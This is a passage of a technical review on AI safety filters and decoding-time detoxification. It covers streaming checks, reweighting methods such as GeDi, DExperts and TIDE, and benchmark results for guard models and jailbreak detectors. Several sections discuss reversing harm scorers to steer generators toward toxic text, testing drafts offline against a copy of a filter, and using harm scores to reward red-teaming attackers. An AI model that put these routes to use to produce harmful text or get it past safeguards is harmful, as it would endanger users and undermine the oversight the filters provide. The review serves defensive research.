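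They estimated the delay by replaying replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 ms. Pausing the generator for every check added 576 ms. Running the checks while the generator worked on the next chunk added only 36 ms, the same as a single check at the end, as long as the generator produced no more than 160 tokens per second. At that speed a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 40 tokens per second, the user would see the first chunk after about 0.3 seconds, instead of waiting 4 seconds for the whole reply. Stopping harmful replies early also saved computation, avoiding an average of 64 to 451 tokens per reply, depending on the test set.

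#### Why unfinished text is harder to judge

A reply that begins "If you mix bleach with ammonia" could continue as a safety warning or as instructions, and a filter can't tell which from the beginning alone. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming filters block harmless text on sensitive subjects and handle jailbreaks less well because they lack the later tokens.

Repeated checks also increase false alarms. If each of 16 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe reply, the filter would flag 15% of safe replies at some point. With a check at each of 160 tokens, it would flag 80%. Real checks aren't independent, since each one covers most of the same text as the one before, so the true figures would be lower.

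Yu and colleagues tested several guard models on StreamSafe, their own collection of exchanges, in which the replies include the generator's reasoning. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.95 on complete exchanges, but when it checked the same kind of text sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe replies at some point. SentGuard, which they trained on partial replies as well as complete ones, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies across five test sets and caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences. On one outside test set, a version of SentGuard trained only on complete replies caught 61% of the harmful ones within two sentences, compared with 89% for the full version.

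Researchers disagree about how to label unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents 29,000 exchanges with harm labels on individual tokens, along with a monitor trained on them. *NExT-Guard* argues that token-level labelling is impractical in fields such as law and medicine, where the line between safe and unsafe is subtle. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains the filter to predict what the reply will become, so nobody has to mark the exact token where the harm begins.

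During streaming, an external encoder of the BERT type must also reread the whole text each time a new chunk arrives, because each token's vector depends on the tokens after it as well as those before. If a 160-token text arrives in chunks of ten, the encoder processes 1,360 tokens in total. Activation probes avoid this rereading, and *Kelp* (2025) describes several streaming filters that use the generator's activations to keep the delay low.

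### Changing the probabilities of the next token

The system can also apply the score before the generator picks a token. Let x be a candidate for the next token, and let S mean that the finished text will be safe. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one event given another to the reverse, gives:

P(x | text so far, S) = P(x | text so far) × P(S | text so far, x) / P(S | text so far)

The first term on the right is the generator's ordinary probability for x. The second is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the text will stay safe if x comes next. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the system can multiply these two terms and rescale the results to add up to 1.

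Suppose only two tokens are possible. Token A has a probability of 0.6 and a safety score of 0.2, and token B has a probability of 0.4 and a safety score of 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.12 and 0.36, which add up to 0.48. Dividing each product by 0.48 gives new probabilities of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. With a perfect scorer, doing this at every token would give the same mix of texts as letting the generator write freely and discarding everything unsafe.

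Developers often raise the safety score to a power to steer the text more strongly. Squaring the scores in the example changes the probabilities to 0.07 and 0.93. This stronger steering goes beyond what Bayes' rule justifies and moves the text further from what the generator would normally write.

Scoring text during generation can be slow, because a generator chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and an ordinary classifier would have to score the text once for each of them, at every step. An earlier method, PPLM, avoided this by training a linear classifier on the generator's hidden states (another name for its activations) and repeatedly adjusting those states to lower the predicted toxicity, but it was still slow. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later reported that PPLM took 25 seconds to write 20 tokens, while the unmodified generator took 0.09 seconds.

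#### GeDi

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GEDI*, used a small language model as the scorer. They trained it on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, with a marker for the label at the start of each one. The model can then estimate how likely any text is under either label. If both labels are equally common:

P(safe | text) = P(text | safe) / [P(text | safe) + P(text | toxic)]

Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both labels, and the small model gives token B a probability of 0.09 under "safe" and 0.01 under "toxic". B's safety score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. A language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once, so two runs of the small model, one for each label, score them all. Krause and colleagues used a model with 345 million parameters to steer GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion. This raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

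People rated 100 samples from each system for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average fell from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how the small model was trained, and ratings of linguistic quality did not fall. Other tests found that GeDi makes the writing worse. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that human raters found its text low in toxicity but less fluent and coherent than a rival method's. Decoding settings may explain some of the difference, since Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token, which tends to produce safer wording than random sampling.

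#### FUDGE

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) follows the formula most directly and is the closest of the three methods to an embedding-based filter. Its scorer is a small recurrent network that reads the text token by token, rather than reading the generator's activations, and keeps a running summary of the text as a vector. A further layer turns this vector into a probability.

Yang and Klein trained the scorer on every possible beginning of each text, labelled according to how the complete text turned out. The scorer therefore learned to predict how the finished text would turn out, much as *Predict, Don't React* later proposed for streaming filters. To save time, it scores only the generator's 200 most likely next tokens.

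The FUDGE paper tested the method on completing rhyming couplets, keeping text on a topic and making translations more formal, but not on toxicity. In the topic test, human raters judged 78% of its texts to be on topic, compared with 16% for the unmodified generator, and found them slightly more fluent. These results are encouraging, but a topic is probably easier to recognise from a few words than harm is.

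#### DExperts

Liu and colleagues dispensed with the classifier. They fine-tuned one small language model on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert), and combined them with the generator:

new probability of x ∝ P(x) × [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 from the generator, 0.1 from the expert and 0.2 from the anti-expert, while token B has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 1, multiplying each generator probability by P⁺/P⁻ gives 0.3 for A and 1.2 for B. After normalization, A's probability falls to 0.2 and B's rises to 0.8. Liu and colleagues used α = 2.

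Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and graded the output with the Perspective API. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 52% to 13%. With GeDi, it was 22%. Generation took about twice as long with the smallest expert models as it did without steering. The method needs only the generator's token probabilities, and they also applied it to a version of GPT-3 available to them only through OpenAI's interface, with similar results. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train models that matched GeDi's performance.

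### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the token probabilities alone and change the generator's input. A generator first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding of its own. Their method, TIDE, shifts these token embeddings until the continuation scores as less toxic:

1. The generator writes a continuation from the current embeddings X, and an external scorer gives it a toxicity score Φ(X).
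2. The system makes 8 or 16 noisy copies of X, has the generator write a continuation from each and scores them all.
3. It estimates which direction raises the score: g = (1/N) Σ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ × Uᵢ. Here Uᵢ is the random noise in copy i, N is the number of copies and μ sets the size of the noise.
4. It moves X a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
5. If the cosine similarity between the new X and the original falls below 0.2, it pulls X back to that limit.
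6. It stops once the toxicity score is below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

A case with a single number shows why step 3 works. Suppose Φ(X) is 0.8 and μ is 0.1. A copy with noise of +1 scores 0.7, and one with noise of −1 scores 0.9. The first contributes (0.7 − 0.8) / 0.1 × 1 = −1, and the second contributes (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.1 × (−1) = −1. The average is −1, so the score falls as X rises, and step 4 increases X. (Moving X the other way would make the text more toxic.)

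The adjustments to the embeddings are too small to change any token. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the adjusted embeddings back into text, they recovered the original prompt every time.

TIDE was tested on GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, none of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model generated three 20-token continuations for each of 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text. The table gives results for three of the models. Toxicity is the highest Perspective score among the three continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model of the same family, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. RAD reweights tokens with a trained scorer, and the table shows the RAD setting whose perplexity was closest to TIDE's. DeStein changes the generator's activations.

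| Generator | Method | Toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | none | 0.59 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 0.53 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | GeDi | 0.30 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | RAD | 0.21 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| GPT-2 Large | DeStein | 0.12 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| GPT-2 Large | TIDE | 0.16 | 0.3% | 5.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 0.34 | 29.5% | 4.28 |
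| Qwen3-4B | RAD | 0.28 | 20.2% | 4.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | TIDE | 0.14 | 0.3% | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | none | 0.57 | 61.7% | 3.54 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | RAD | 0.19 | 9.8% | 5.19 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | TIDE | 0.18 | 6.0% | 5.21 |

TIDE balances low toxicity and fluency well, though its lead over RAD on Llama is small. DExperts does much worse here than in its own paper. One likely reason is that the generators ran at a temperature of 0.1, so they nearly always picked the most probable token. Saglam and Kalogerias explain the failure of another reweighting method, SASA, in the same way, because modest changes to the probabilities rarely change which token ranks first.

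TIDE is also slow. It took an average of 9 seconds per prompt on Llama, compared with 1 second for RAD, although half of the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less. These times are for 20 tokens, and each trial would take longer with a full chat reply. At a temperature of 1, where the output is more random, TIDE had to average each score over eight continuations, or 72 per round. In this setting, it eliminated toxic continuations on GPT-2, as measured by Perspective, but perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0.

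### Lower scores and actual harm

Steering methods favour any text the scorer rates as safe, even if it is harmful. In the two-token example, suppose B begins a veiled threat that the scorer rates as safe. Reweighting then raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.75. Blocking would also miss the threat, but wouldn't make it more likely.

Results look better than they should when the same scorer both steers the text and grades it. TIDE stops as soon as the Perspective score is below 0.5, and the table counts continuations that Perspective scores above 0.5, so the figures of 0.3% mostly show that the stopping rule works. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the text with Detoxify, another toxicity classifier. TIDE still had lower toxicity than RAD on all four generators. Its lead on GPT-2 fell from 25% with Perspective to 6% with Detoxify, but its lead on Qwen rose from 48% to 62%. The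 improvement is therefore not due only to errors specific to Perspective, although two automatic scorers can make the same mistakes.

Human ratings are better evidence, and they show that some of the reduction in harm is real. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per system, and systems with lower Perspective scores generally received lower toxicity ratings. But after strong detoxification, much of the text that Perspective still flagged was not toxic in the raters' view, so lowering the scores further would have removed little harm.

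Human raters also found a smaller improvement from DExperts than the automatic test did. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and judged the DExperts text less toxic than plain GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. On the automatic test, which used Perspective, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 52% to 13%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the raters judged individual continuations, and most of what GPT-2 writes after a non-toxic prompt is harmless.

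## Can the same scoring model help produce harmful text?

A harm score ranks texts from safest to most harmful. A filter uses this ranking to discard the most harmful texts, but someone else could use it to keep only those.

In the two-token example from the previous section, the generator gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4, and their harm scores are 0.8 and 0.1. Steering towards harm multiplies each probability by the token's harm score, which gives 0.48 and 0.04, or about 0.92 and 0.08 after rescaling. Steering towards safety instead lowered A's probability to 0.25.

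Drug designers faced a similar problem in 2022. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review article, describes how researchers reversed the toxicity score in a drug-design model, which then generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers published the result as a warning. They didn't make any of the molecules, so the actual toxicity is unknown.

### What the developers of steering methods say

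Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use any detoxification method of this kind, including DExperts, to generate hateful text automatically. Yang and Klein give a similar warning about FUDGE, but think research on controlling generators is still worthwhile because it can also reduce harm.

The DExperts paper also shows that steering can work in both directions, though for sentiment rather than harm. Liu and colleagues trained one small model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, and used the pair to steer GPT-2 Large. With prompts that normally led to positive and negative text about equally often, steering made 94% of the continuations positive in one direction and 96% negative in the other. Steering against the tone of the prompt was harder. It made 64% of continuations negative after positive prompts, but only 36% positive after negative prompts.

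In their paper on TIDE, the method that adjusts a prompt's embeddings, Saglam and Kalogerias say that a user could run it backwards to produce highly toxic text. They doubt that this would have "meaningful malicious utility", because they built TIDE for pretrained models that only continue a text.

This argument is a good one for the tested models, which had no safety training. Even without steering, GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation for most of the test prompts. Anyone who wants toxic text from such a model can get it by trying a few prompts, so reversing TIDE would save little effort.

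This reason for dismissing reversal doesn't apply to a capable generator with safety training. Such a generator refuses most harmful requests, so a method that made it comply would give the user something new. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) have since applied nearly the same method to five safety-trained models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, again to reduce harm. They gave each model 2,000 jailbreak prompts and scored the replies with OpenAI's moderation service. The number of cases with flagged replies fell from 804 to 59 out of 10,000, and all 59 came from the smallest model. These figures probably overstate the improvement because the same service guided the method and graded the results. Even so, the method clearly affects safety-trained models.

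The new paper reports that reversing the method "failed to produce meaningfully harmful outputs" in earlier experiments. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest two reasons. A safety-trained model's ordinary replies usually have very low harm scores, so small changes to the embeddings barely affect the score and don't show which direction increases harm. Most small changes also lead to another refusal, and the method's random search is too local to find the rare inputs that get past the safety training.

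These explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. The paper gives no figures for the reversed runs and doesn't name the models. The failure of one method with a small search budget is also weak evidence about other ways of steering.

A better reason to think that reversing TIDE adds little risk is that anyone able to do it has more direct ways to produce harmful text. The method needs the generator's input embeddings, which in practice means an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards on these models are much easier to remove than those on closed models, for example through further fine-tuning. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

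### Three routes to harm

Besides using a filter to select or steer text, a person could test drafts against it in private or reuse the harmful examples its developers collected. The risk of each misuse depends on what access it requires and what the person could already do without the filter.

| Route | Access needed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the worst of several replies | a scorer and ordinary use of the generator | less reading to find the most harmful reply |
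| Reweight the next token | a scorer and the generator's token probabilities | a higher share of harmful text, if the generator can write it |
| Adjust the prompt's embeddings | a scorer and the generator's input embeddings | little for models without safety training; unclear for others |
| Test drafts offline | a copy of the filter, or of a similar one | unlimited private attempts to get text past it |
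| Reuse the training examples | the dataset | ready-made harmful text, and material for training a harmful generator |

Selecting the worst reply requires the least access, but it is also the easiest method to notice on a commercial service, where the provider can see the repeated requests and filter the replies. Reweighting tokens requires more access. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3, OpenAI's interface gave them the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step. A reversed scorer could matter more for a closed model like GPT-3 than for an open one, because users can't download a closed model and remove its safeguards. The provider can prevent reweighting by withholding token probabilities.

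A person with a private copy of the filter can test drafts offline without using the generator or being seen, whereas testing against a live service risks being noticed and losing the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about generators, that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones where the supplier can't monitor them. The benefit of testing on a copy of a filter depends on how closely it resembles the filter in use. Private testing can help existing harmful text get through, but it doesn't make the text more harmful.

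The risk of releasing the training examples depends on what they contain. Toxic comments are easy to find online, so another collection of them adds little risk. A tested set of jailbreaks or a collection of detailed harmful replies could add much more. Someone can also use such examples to train a harmful generator, like the anti-expert in DExperts. A developer can avoid this risk by publishing a classifier head without its training data.

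### Generating harmful examples to improve filters

Developers also generate harmful text to train filters, because existing datasets have gaps. In many datasets of online comments, most mentions of minority groups occur in hateful text. Filters trained on these datasets can learn to flag any mention of these groups, while missing hatred expressed in polite language.

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They aimed for equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements, and 98% of the statements contain no swearwords or slurs. For 14,174 of them, they also used the scores of HateBERT, an existing toxicity classifier, to steer GPT-3 toward either toxic statements that HateBERT would miss or harmless ones that it would wrongly flag.

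They then fine-tuned HateBERT and a second classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, on the generated statements and tested both on three collections of standalone statements (not prompts or replies), most of them written by humans. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on one collection, from 0.60 to 0.67 on another and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the third. ToxDectRoBERTa's rose by between 0.05 and 0.09. In training sets of equal size, steered statements helped ToxDectRoBERTa more than ordinary generated ones on all three collections, but they helped HateBERT more on only one.

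*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) used generated examples to train a filter small enough for a phone. One language model wrote 100,000 harmful prompts, a second wrote a refusal to each, and a third wrote a harmful reply to each. Llama Guard 3 labelled the results. The researchers added them to an existing dataset and used the combined data to fine-tune DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million parameters.

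The generated examples raised the filter's area under the precision–recall curve (roughly its average precision across all levels of recall) from 0.80 to 0.84, averaged over four test sets. The much larger Llama Guard 3 scored 0.77. Nearly all of the improvement came from the two sets that contain only prompts, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and from 0.68 to 0.76. On the two sets of exchanges, it stayed at about 0.88 and 0.83. The method made the filter better at recognising harmful requests, but there is little sign that it helped with replies.

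Developers can also use harm scores as a reward when red-teaming a generator, or searching it for weaknesses. Lee and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that draw harmful replies from a target generator, rewarding it when a filter gave the exchange a high harm score. Training took about 9 hours with their small filter, compared with 17 hours with Llama Guard 3. An attacker could also use a filter's scores to seek out harmful text, but here the developer can fix the problems found before release.

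### What a scorer can't supply

A scorer can only select from what the generator can write. In the two-token example, a token with a probability of 0 would stay at 0 however high its harm score was. If a generator can't produce correct instructions for making a dangerous substance, ranking its drafts won't provide the missing steps.

Selection could still help with tasks that the generator gets right only occasionally. If it gives correct instructions once in 1,000 attempts, a scorer that recognised correct instructions could pick out that one attempt. But harm filters learn from labels for harmful content, which don't usually record whether instructions would work. Saglam and Kalogerias note that OpenAI's moderation service gives a high score even to a refusal that repeats the harmful request. A person who kept the highest-scoring replies might therefore collect refusals and useless instructions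 along with anything dangerous.

The red-teaming experiment shows that a weak scorer can mislead. When Lee and colleagues used either of two older toxicity classifiers as the judge, the average harm score during training reached 0.84, but Llama Guard 3 scored the final results at 0.00. With their own filter as the judge, the two figures were 0.83 and 0.82. Some of that agreement is to be expected, since Llama Guard 3 had labelled the filter's training data. Still, the comparison suggests that a more accurate filter is also more useful for producing harmful text.

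In the ToxiGen study, Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GPT-3 harmless example sentences and steered it towards text that HateBERT would classify as toxic. On 63 prompts, human raters judged 92% of the steered statements non-toxic, compared with 95% of the unsteered ones. In a larger sample, the figures were 93% for steered statements and 90% for unsteered ones, so steering didn't reliably make the text more toxic. It raised the share of harmless statements that HateBERT misclassified from 11% to 16%. However, the example sentences made GPT-3 more likely to write harmless text, and steering might have a greater effect without them.

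The limit on expertise offers no protection against harassment or hate speech, which require no expertise. It also offers less protection when a capable generator has the knowledge but refuses to share it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". If that is true of safety training, the generator may still have harmful knowledge that steering can bring out. Removing harmful topics from the pretraining data is a more direct solution because it keeps that knowledge out of the generator. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that this can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly.

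### Decisions about what to publish

Hartvigsen and colleagues published their code, dataset and prompts, although they recognised that others could use their methods to spread machine-generated hate speech. They argued that ignoring this possibility would not make it go away, and that their work would help people fight such speech. Lee and colleagues also published their filter, code and generated examples. Their ethics statement covers safety, cost and environmental impact, but not misuse.

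A more recent project, described in *DACE* (2026), released less. It uses an attacker model to make another model's safety training more robust. The researchers withheld the attacker model's weights and removed operational details from the public collection of attacks. Anyone who wants the full collection must agree not to misuse it. These restrictions cover the parts most useful to a human attacker, although an agreement can't stop someone willing to break it.

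OpenAI faced a related decision in August 2025, when it released the open-weight generator gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the company found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to misuse. Other open-weight models performed about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities but went ahead with it.

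Releasing another toxicity classifier gives an attacker little help because many are already public, but a new collection of working jailbreaks could help much more. Developers can't recall a filter or dataset once people have downloaded it, so when the risk is unclear, they have good reason to restrict access at first and widen it later.

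## How much harmful text do these filters catch?

Embedding-based filters caught 76% to 96% of harmful text and wrongly flagged 1% to 11% of harmless text in the main published tests on prompts similar to their training examples. There is far less evidence about model replies. Many comparisons with guard models also favour the small filters, because developers trained these filters on the same collections that supplied the test texts.

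### HoloAegis and the guard models

Li and colleagues compared HoloAegis, their filter with safe and unsafe anchors, with two guard models. On 1,500 ToxicChat prompts, HoloAegis had an AUC of 0.962, about the same as WildGuard (0.963) and higher than the smallest ShieldGemma (0.862). On 320 HarmBench texts, HoloAegis had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.789 for WildGuard. It did much worse than WildGuard on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

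These figures come from the second version of the paper, released in September 2026. In the first version, the results for separate types of harm had no traceable experimental records, and the guard models' scores came from other papers, which had used different test texts. The second version replaces both with new measurements.

The ToxicChat result is more convincing than the HarmBench result. ToxicChat consists of real users' prompts, both toxic and harmless, so a filter can't do well just by recognising which collection a text came from. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues don't state where the harmless texts in that test came from. If those texts were written in a different style, HoloAegis could have separated them by style alone. It had an advantage in doing so because its anchors came from each benchmark's own training data.

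WildGuard's low score on HarmBench is also surprising because *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.99 for it on HarmBench prompts, though possibly on a different selection. Li and colleagues think that WildGuard struggles with harms outside its list, while HarmBench's requests are phrased as commands and lie close together in the embedding space. The choice of harmless texts could explain the gap equally well.

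Even an AUC of 0.96 can mean many false alarms. In the earlier ToxicChat comparison, HoloAegis wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless prompts when its threshold was set to catch 90% of the toxic ones. The simple similarity threshold wrongly flagged 34.7% at the same recall. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts and 7.5% of them are toxic, the same share as in the training data. HoloAegis would catch 675 of the 750 toxic prompts and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

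### Which harms are easiest to catch?

Li and colleagues also tested HoloAegis on four categories of harm from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and replies. On the questions alone, the AUC was 0.960 for sexual content, 0.895 for violence, 0.885 for hate and harassment, and 0.798 for illegal acts.

One argument is that a category is easier to detect when its texts resemble one another. Sexual content has a distinctive vocabulary, so its embeddings lie close together and a new example is likely to fall near an unsafe anchor. The illegal-acts category, however, combines financial crime, drugs and weapons, privacy violations, misinformation and other unethical behaviour. A question about insider trading has little in common with one about buying a gun, and may lie closer to harmless questions about finance.

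This explanation fits the way the filter works, but the evidence for it is limited. Li and colleagues call it a "law" from only six categories (the four above, jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes). They don't separately measure how similar the texts in each category are. The label counts offer some support. One label accounts for about 90% of the violence category, even though that category also combines several harms, including self-harm and terrorism. The largest label in the illegal-acts category accounts for just under half of it.

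The AUC for BeaverTails as a whole was 0.77, lower than in any of the four categories. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mixture of harms. Part of the difference may also come from questions with several harm labels, which can appear in several categories but count only once in the overall figure. If these questions are easier to recognise, they would raise the category scores more than the overall score.

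### Classifier heads on prompt embeddings

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven classifier heads on the same embeddings for their filter, Reflex-Guard. The best one combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. At a threshold of 0.25, it caught 95.9% of harmful prompts. A faster head caught 95.8%, with a delay of 37.6 ms that excludes some of the overhead. The paper's summary incorrectly pairs this delay with the best head's 95.9%. In tests of the complete system, the median delay was 42 ms for the faster head and 53 ms for the best one.

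The only false-positive rate reported at this threshold is 5.4%, for logistic regression, which caught 94.7% of harmful prompts. That rate may be too low, because the precision and recall for logistic regression imply about 7%. The same calculation gives about 5% for the best head.

It is also unclear whether the test prompts came from new sources. According to the paper, the harmful test prompts came from sources not used to train the heads, and made up 56% of the test set. But the accuracy, precision and recall of all seven heads fit a test set that was about 51% harmful, the same share as in the full dataset. The results may therefore come from a random split, with the same sources in both training and test data. This would make the test easier, especially since the dataset includes 800 prompts that Ahmed and colleagues produced by rewording 100 originals, so near-copies would appear in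 both sets.

The comparison with Llama Guard 2 is also weak, because its 95.2% recall came from earlier work rather than a test on these prompts.

#### A fine-tuned encoder against Llama Guard

Zheng and colleagues tested their fine-tuned encoder, which has 67 million parameters, on 1,037 prompts from Nvidia's AEGIS dataset. The table compares its scores with those of larger models. The second column shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

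| Filter | Area under the precision–recall curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Sentence-BERT | 0.946 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard, original | 0.930 | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard, retrained by Nvidia (defensive) | 0.941 | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | not given | 0.89 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.895 | 0.34 |
| Perspective API | 0.860 | 0.24 |

The small encoder beat the original Llama Guard by a wide margin in F1 but only a small one in the area under the curve. Llama Guard therefore ranked the prompts almost as well, and most of its low F1 probably came from a threshold that didn't suit Nvidia's definition of harm. A developer could fix much of the low F1 by choosing a new threshold.

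The comparison also used different versions of the test data. Zheng and colleagues copied the scores for Llama Guard and several other models from the AEGIS paper, which counted ambiguous "Needs Caution" prompts as unsafe. For their own test, they removed these prompts and changed some of the remaining labels where annotators had disagreed, which probably made the test easier. They report no false-positive rate.

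More training data would probably improve the filter. In smaller experiments, its accuracy rose steadily from 83.9% with a fifth of the fine-tuning data to 87.8% with all of it.

#### Jailbreaks at low false-positive rates

Galinkin and Sablotny give both error rates for each of their jailbreak filters, which makes their results easier to interpret. They held back a fifth of their prompts for testing, and about 9% of those were jailbreaks.

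| Filter | Encoder | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Snowflake | 0.9% | 78% | 0.83 |
| Random forest | NVE5 | 0.9% | 76% | 0.82 |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 2.4% | 87% | 0.82 |
| Stored bank, closest match | NV-Embed | 3.1% | 88% | 0.79 |
| Stored bank, ten closest matches | NV-Embed | 4.1% | 87% | 0.75 |

The random forest with Snowflake embeddings has the best F1, but it misses 22% of jailbreaks, while the neural network misses 13%. Among 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks, using the network instead of the forest would catch about 9 more jailbreaks and cause about 140 more false alarms. The better choice again depends on whether a second filter checks the flagged prompts.

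PromptGuard, a jailbreak detector from Meta, had a recall of 88% on the same test but wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary prompts. This comparison favours the new filters, since their training and test prompts came from the same pool.

The Snowflake filter did even better on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts that people had shared online. Its recall was 96% and its false-positive rate was 0.4%. Galinkin and Sablotny call this their most realistic test. But JailbreakHub comes from the same research project as most of their training data, so many of its prompts may have been similar or identical to ones in the training data. On the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, which come from a different source, the filter's recall was only 19%.

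### Probes on the generator's activations

Khatri and colleagues trained a separate activation probe for each of three datasets, all on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | What the labels describe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, direct requests only | prompt | 99.7% | 98.5% | 0.99 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | prompt | 85.8% | 81.4% | 0.84 |
| BeaverTails | reply | 84.1% | 81.4% | 0.83 |

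Khatri and colleagues got the 0.99 using only WildJailbreak's direct requests, both harmful and harmless. They left out its adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't measure performance on jailbreaks. The AEGIS 2.0 result is a better guide to performance on varied prompts, and the probe missed almost a fifth of the harmful prompts in that dataset.

The guard models' scores again come from other papers. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.82 on AEGIS 2.0, slightly below the probe, and 0.84 on BeaverTails, slightly above it. These differences are too small to show which is better, particularly since the probes were trained on data from the same collections.

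Jiao and colleagues used SIREN, which combines activations from every layer, for a more controlled comparison. They trained it on four general-purpose generators and compared each version with a guard model that other developers had fine-tuned from the same generator. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for safe ones, over seven benchmarks.

| Generator | SIREN | Guard model from the same generator |
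|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.817 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.857 | 0.707 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.867 | 0.834 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.770 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN had the higher average in every pair, and its score barely changed with the size of the generator. Combining layers improved its score. On Qwen3-4B, a linear probe on the best single layer had a macro F1 of about 0.79, roughly 8 points below the full system.

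SIREN was trained on examples from all seven benchmarks, which probably accounts for part of its lead. The gap was largest on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where the Qwen3-4B version scored 0.91 and the guard model 0.78. On the WildGuard benchmark, the guard model scored higher, 0.91 to 0.88.

SIREN's precision and recall were also similar to each other on every benchmark, but the smallest Qwen3Guard's recall was 95% on one benchmark and 63% on another. Jiao and colleagues suggest that general-purpose generators contain a consistent concept of harm. A simpler explanation is that SIREN had learned from each benchmark's own labels, while the guard models applied a policy that matched some benchmarks better than others.

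### Results on replies

Li and colleagues report the clearest results on replies for a filter with a frozen external encoder. They repeated their BeaverTails category test on the replies, which was fairer than scoring the questions because BeaverTails labels describe the reply.

| Category | AUC on questions | AUC on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Violence | 0.895 | 0.921 |
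| Hate and harassment | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| Illegal acts | 0.798 | 0.834 |

HoloAegis did slightly better on replies, with an average AUC of 0.899 compared with 0.885. The largest gain was in illegal acts, where Li and colleagues think more of the harm lies in the answer than in the question.

The question alone predicted whether the answer was harmful almost as well as the answer itself did. This may be because most harmful questions in BeaverTails received harmful answers, or because the embedding of an answer mainly reflects its subject, which is already clear from the question. The second explanation would be a serious problem for an output filter, which has to distinguish harmful instructions from a refusal on the same subject. A test that paired harmful replies with refusals of the same requests could show which explanation is right.

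#### Fine-tuned encoders

The exchange filter that Abdulkadir tested is based on ModernBERT, a recent BERT-style encoder. The blocking results described earlier don't show its recall, because they were scored with the filter's own classifications and nobody labelled the replies independently.

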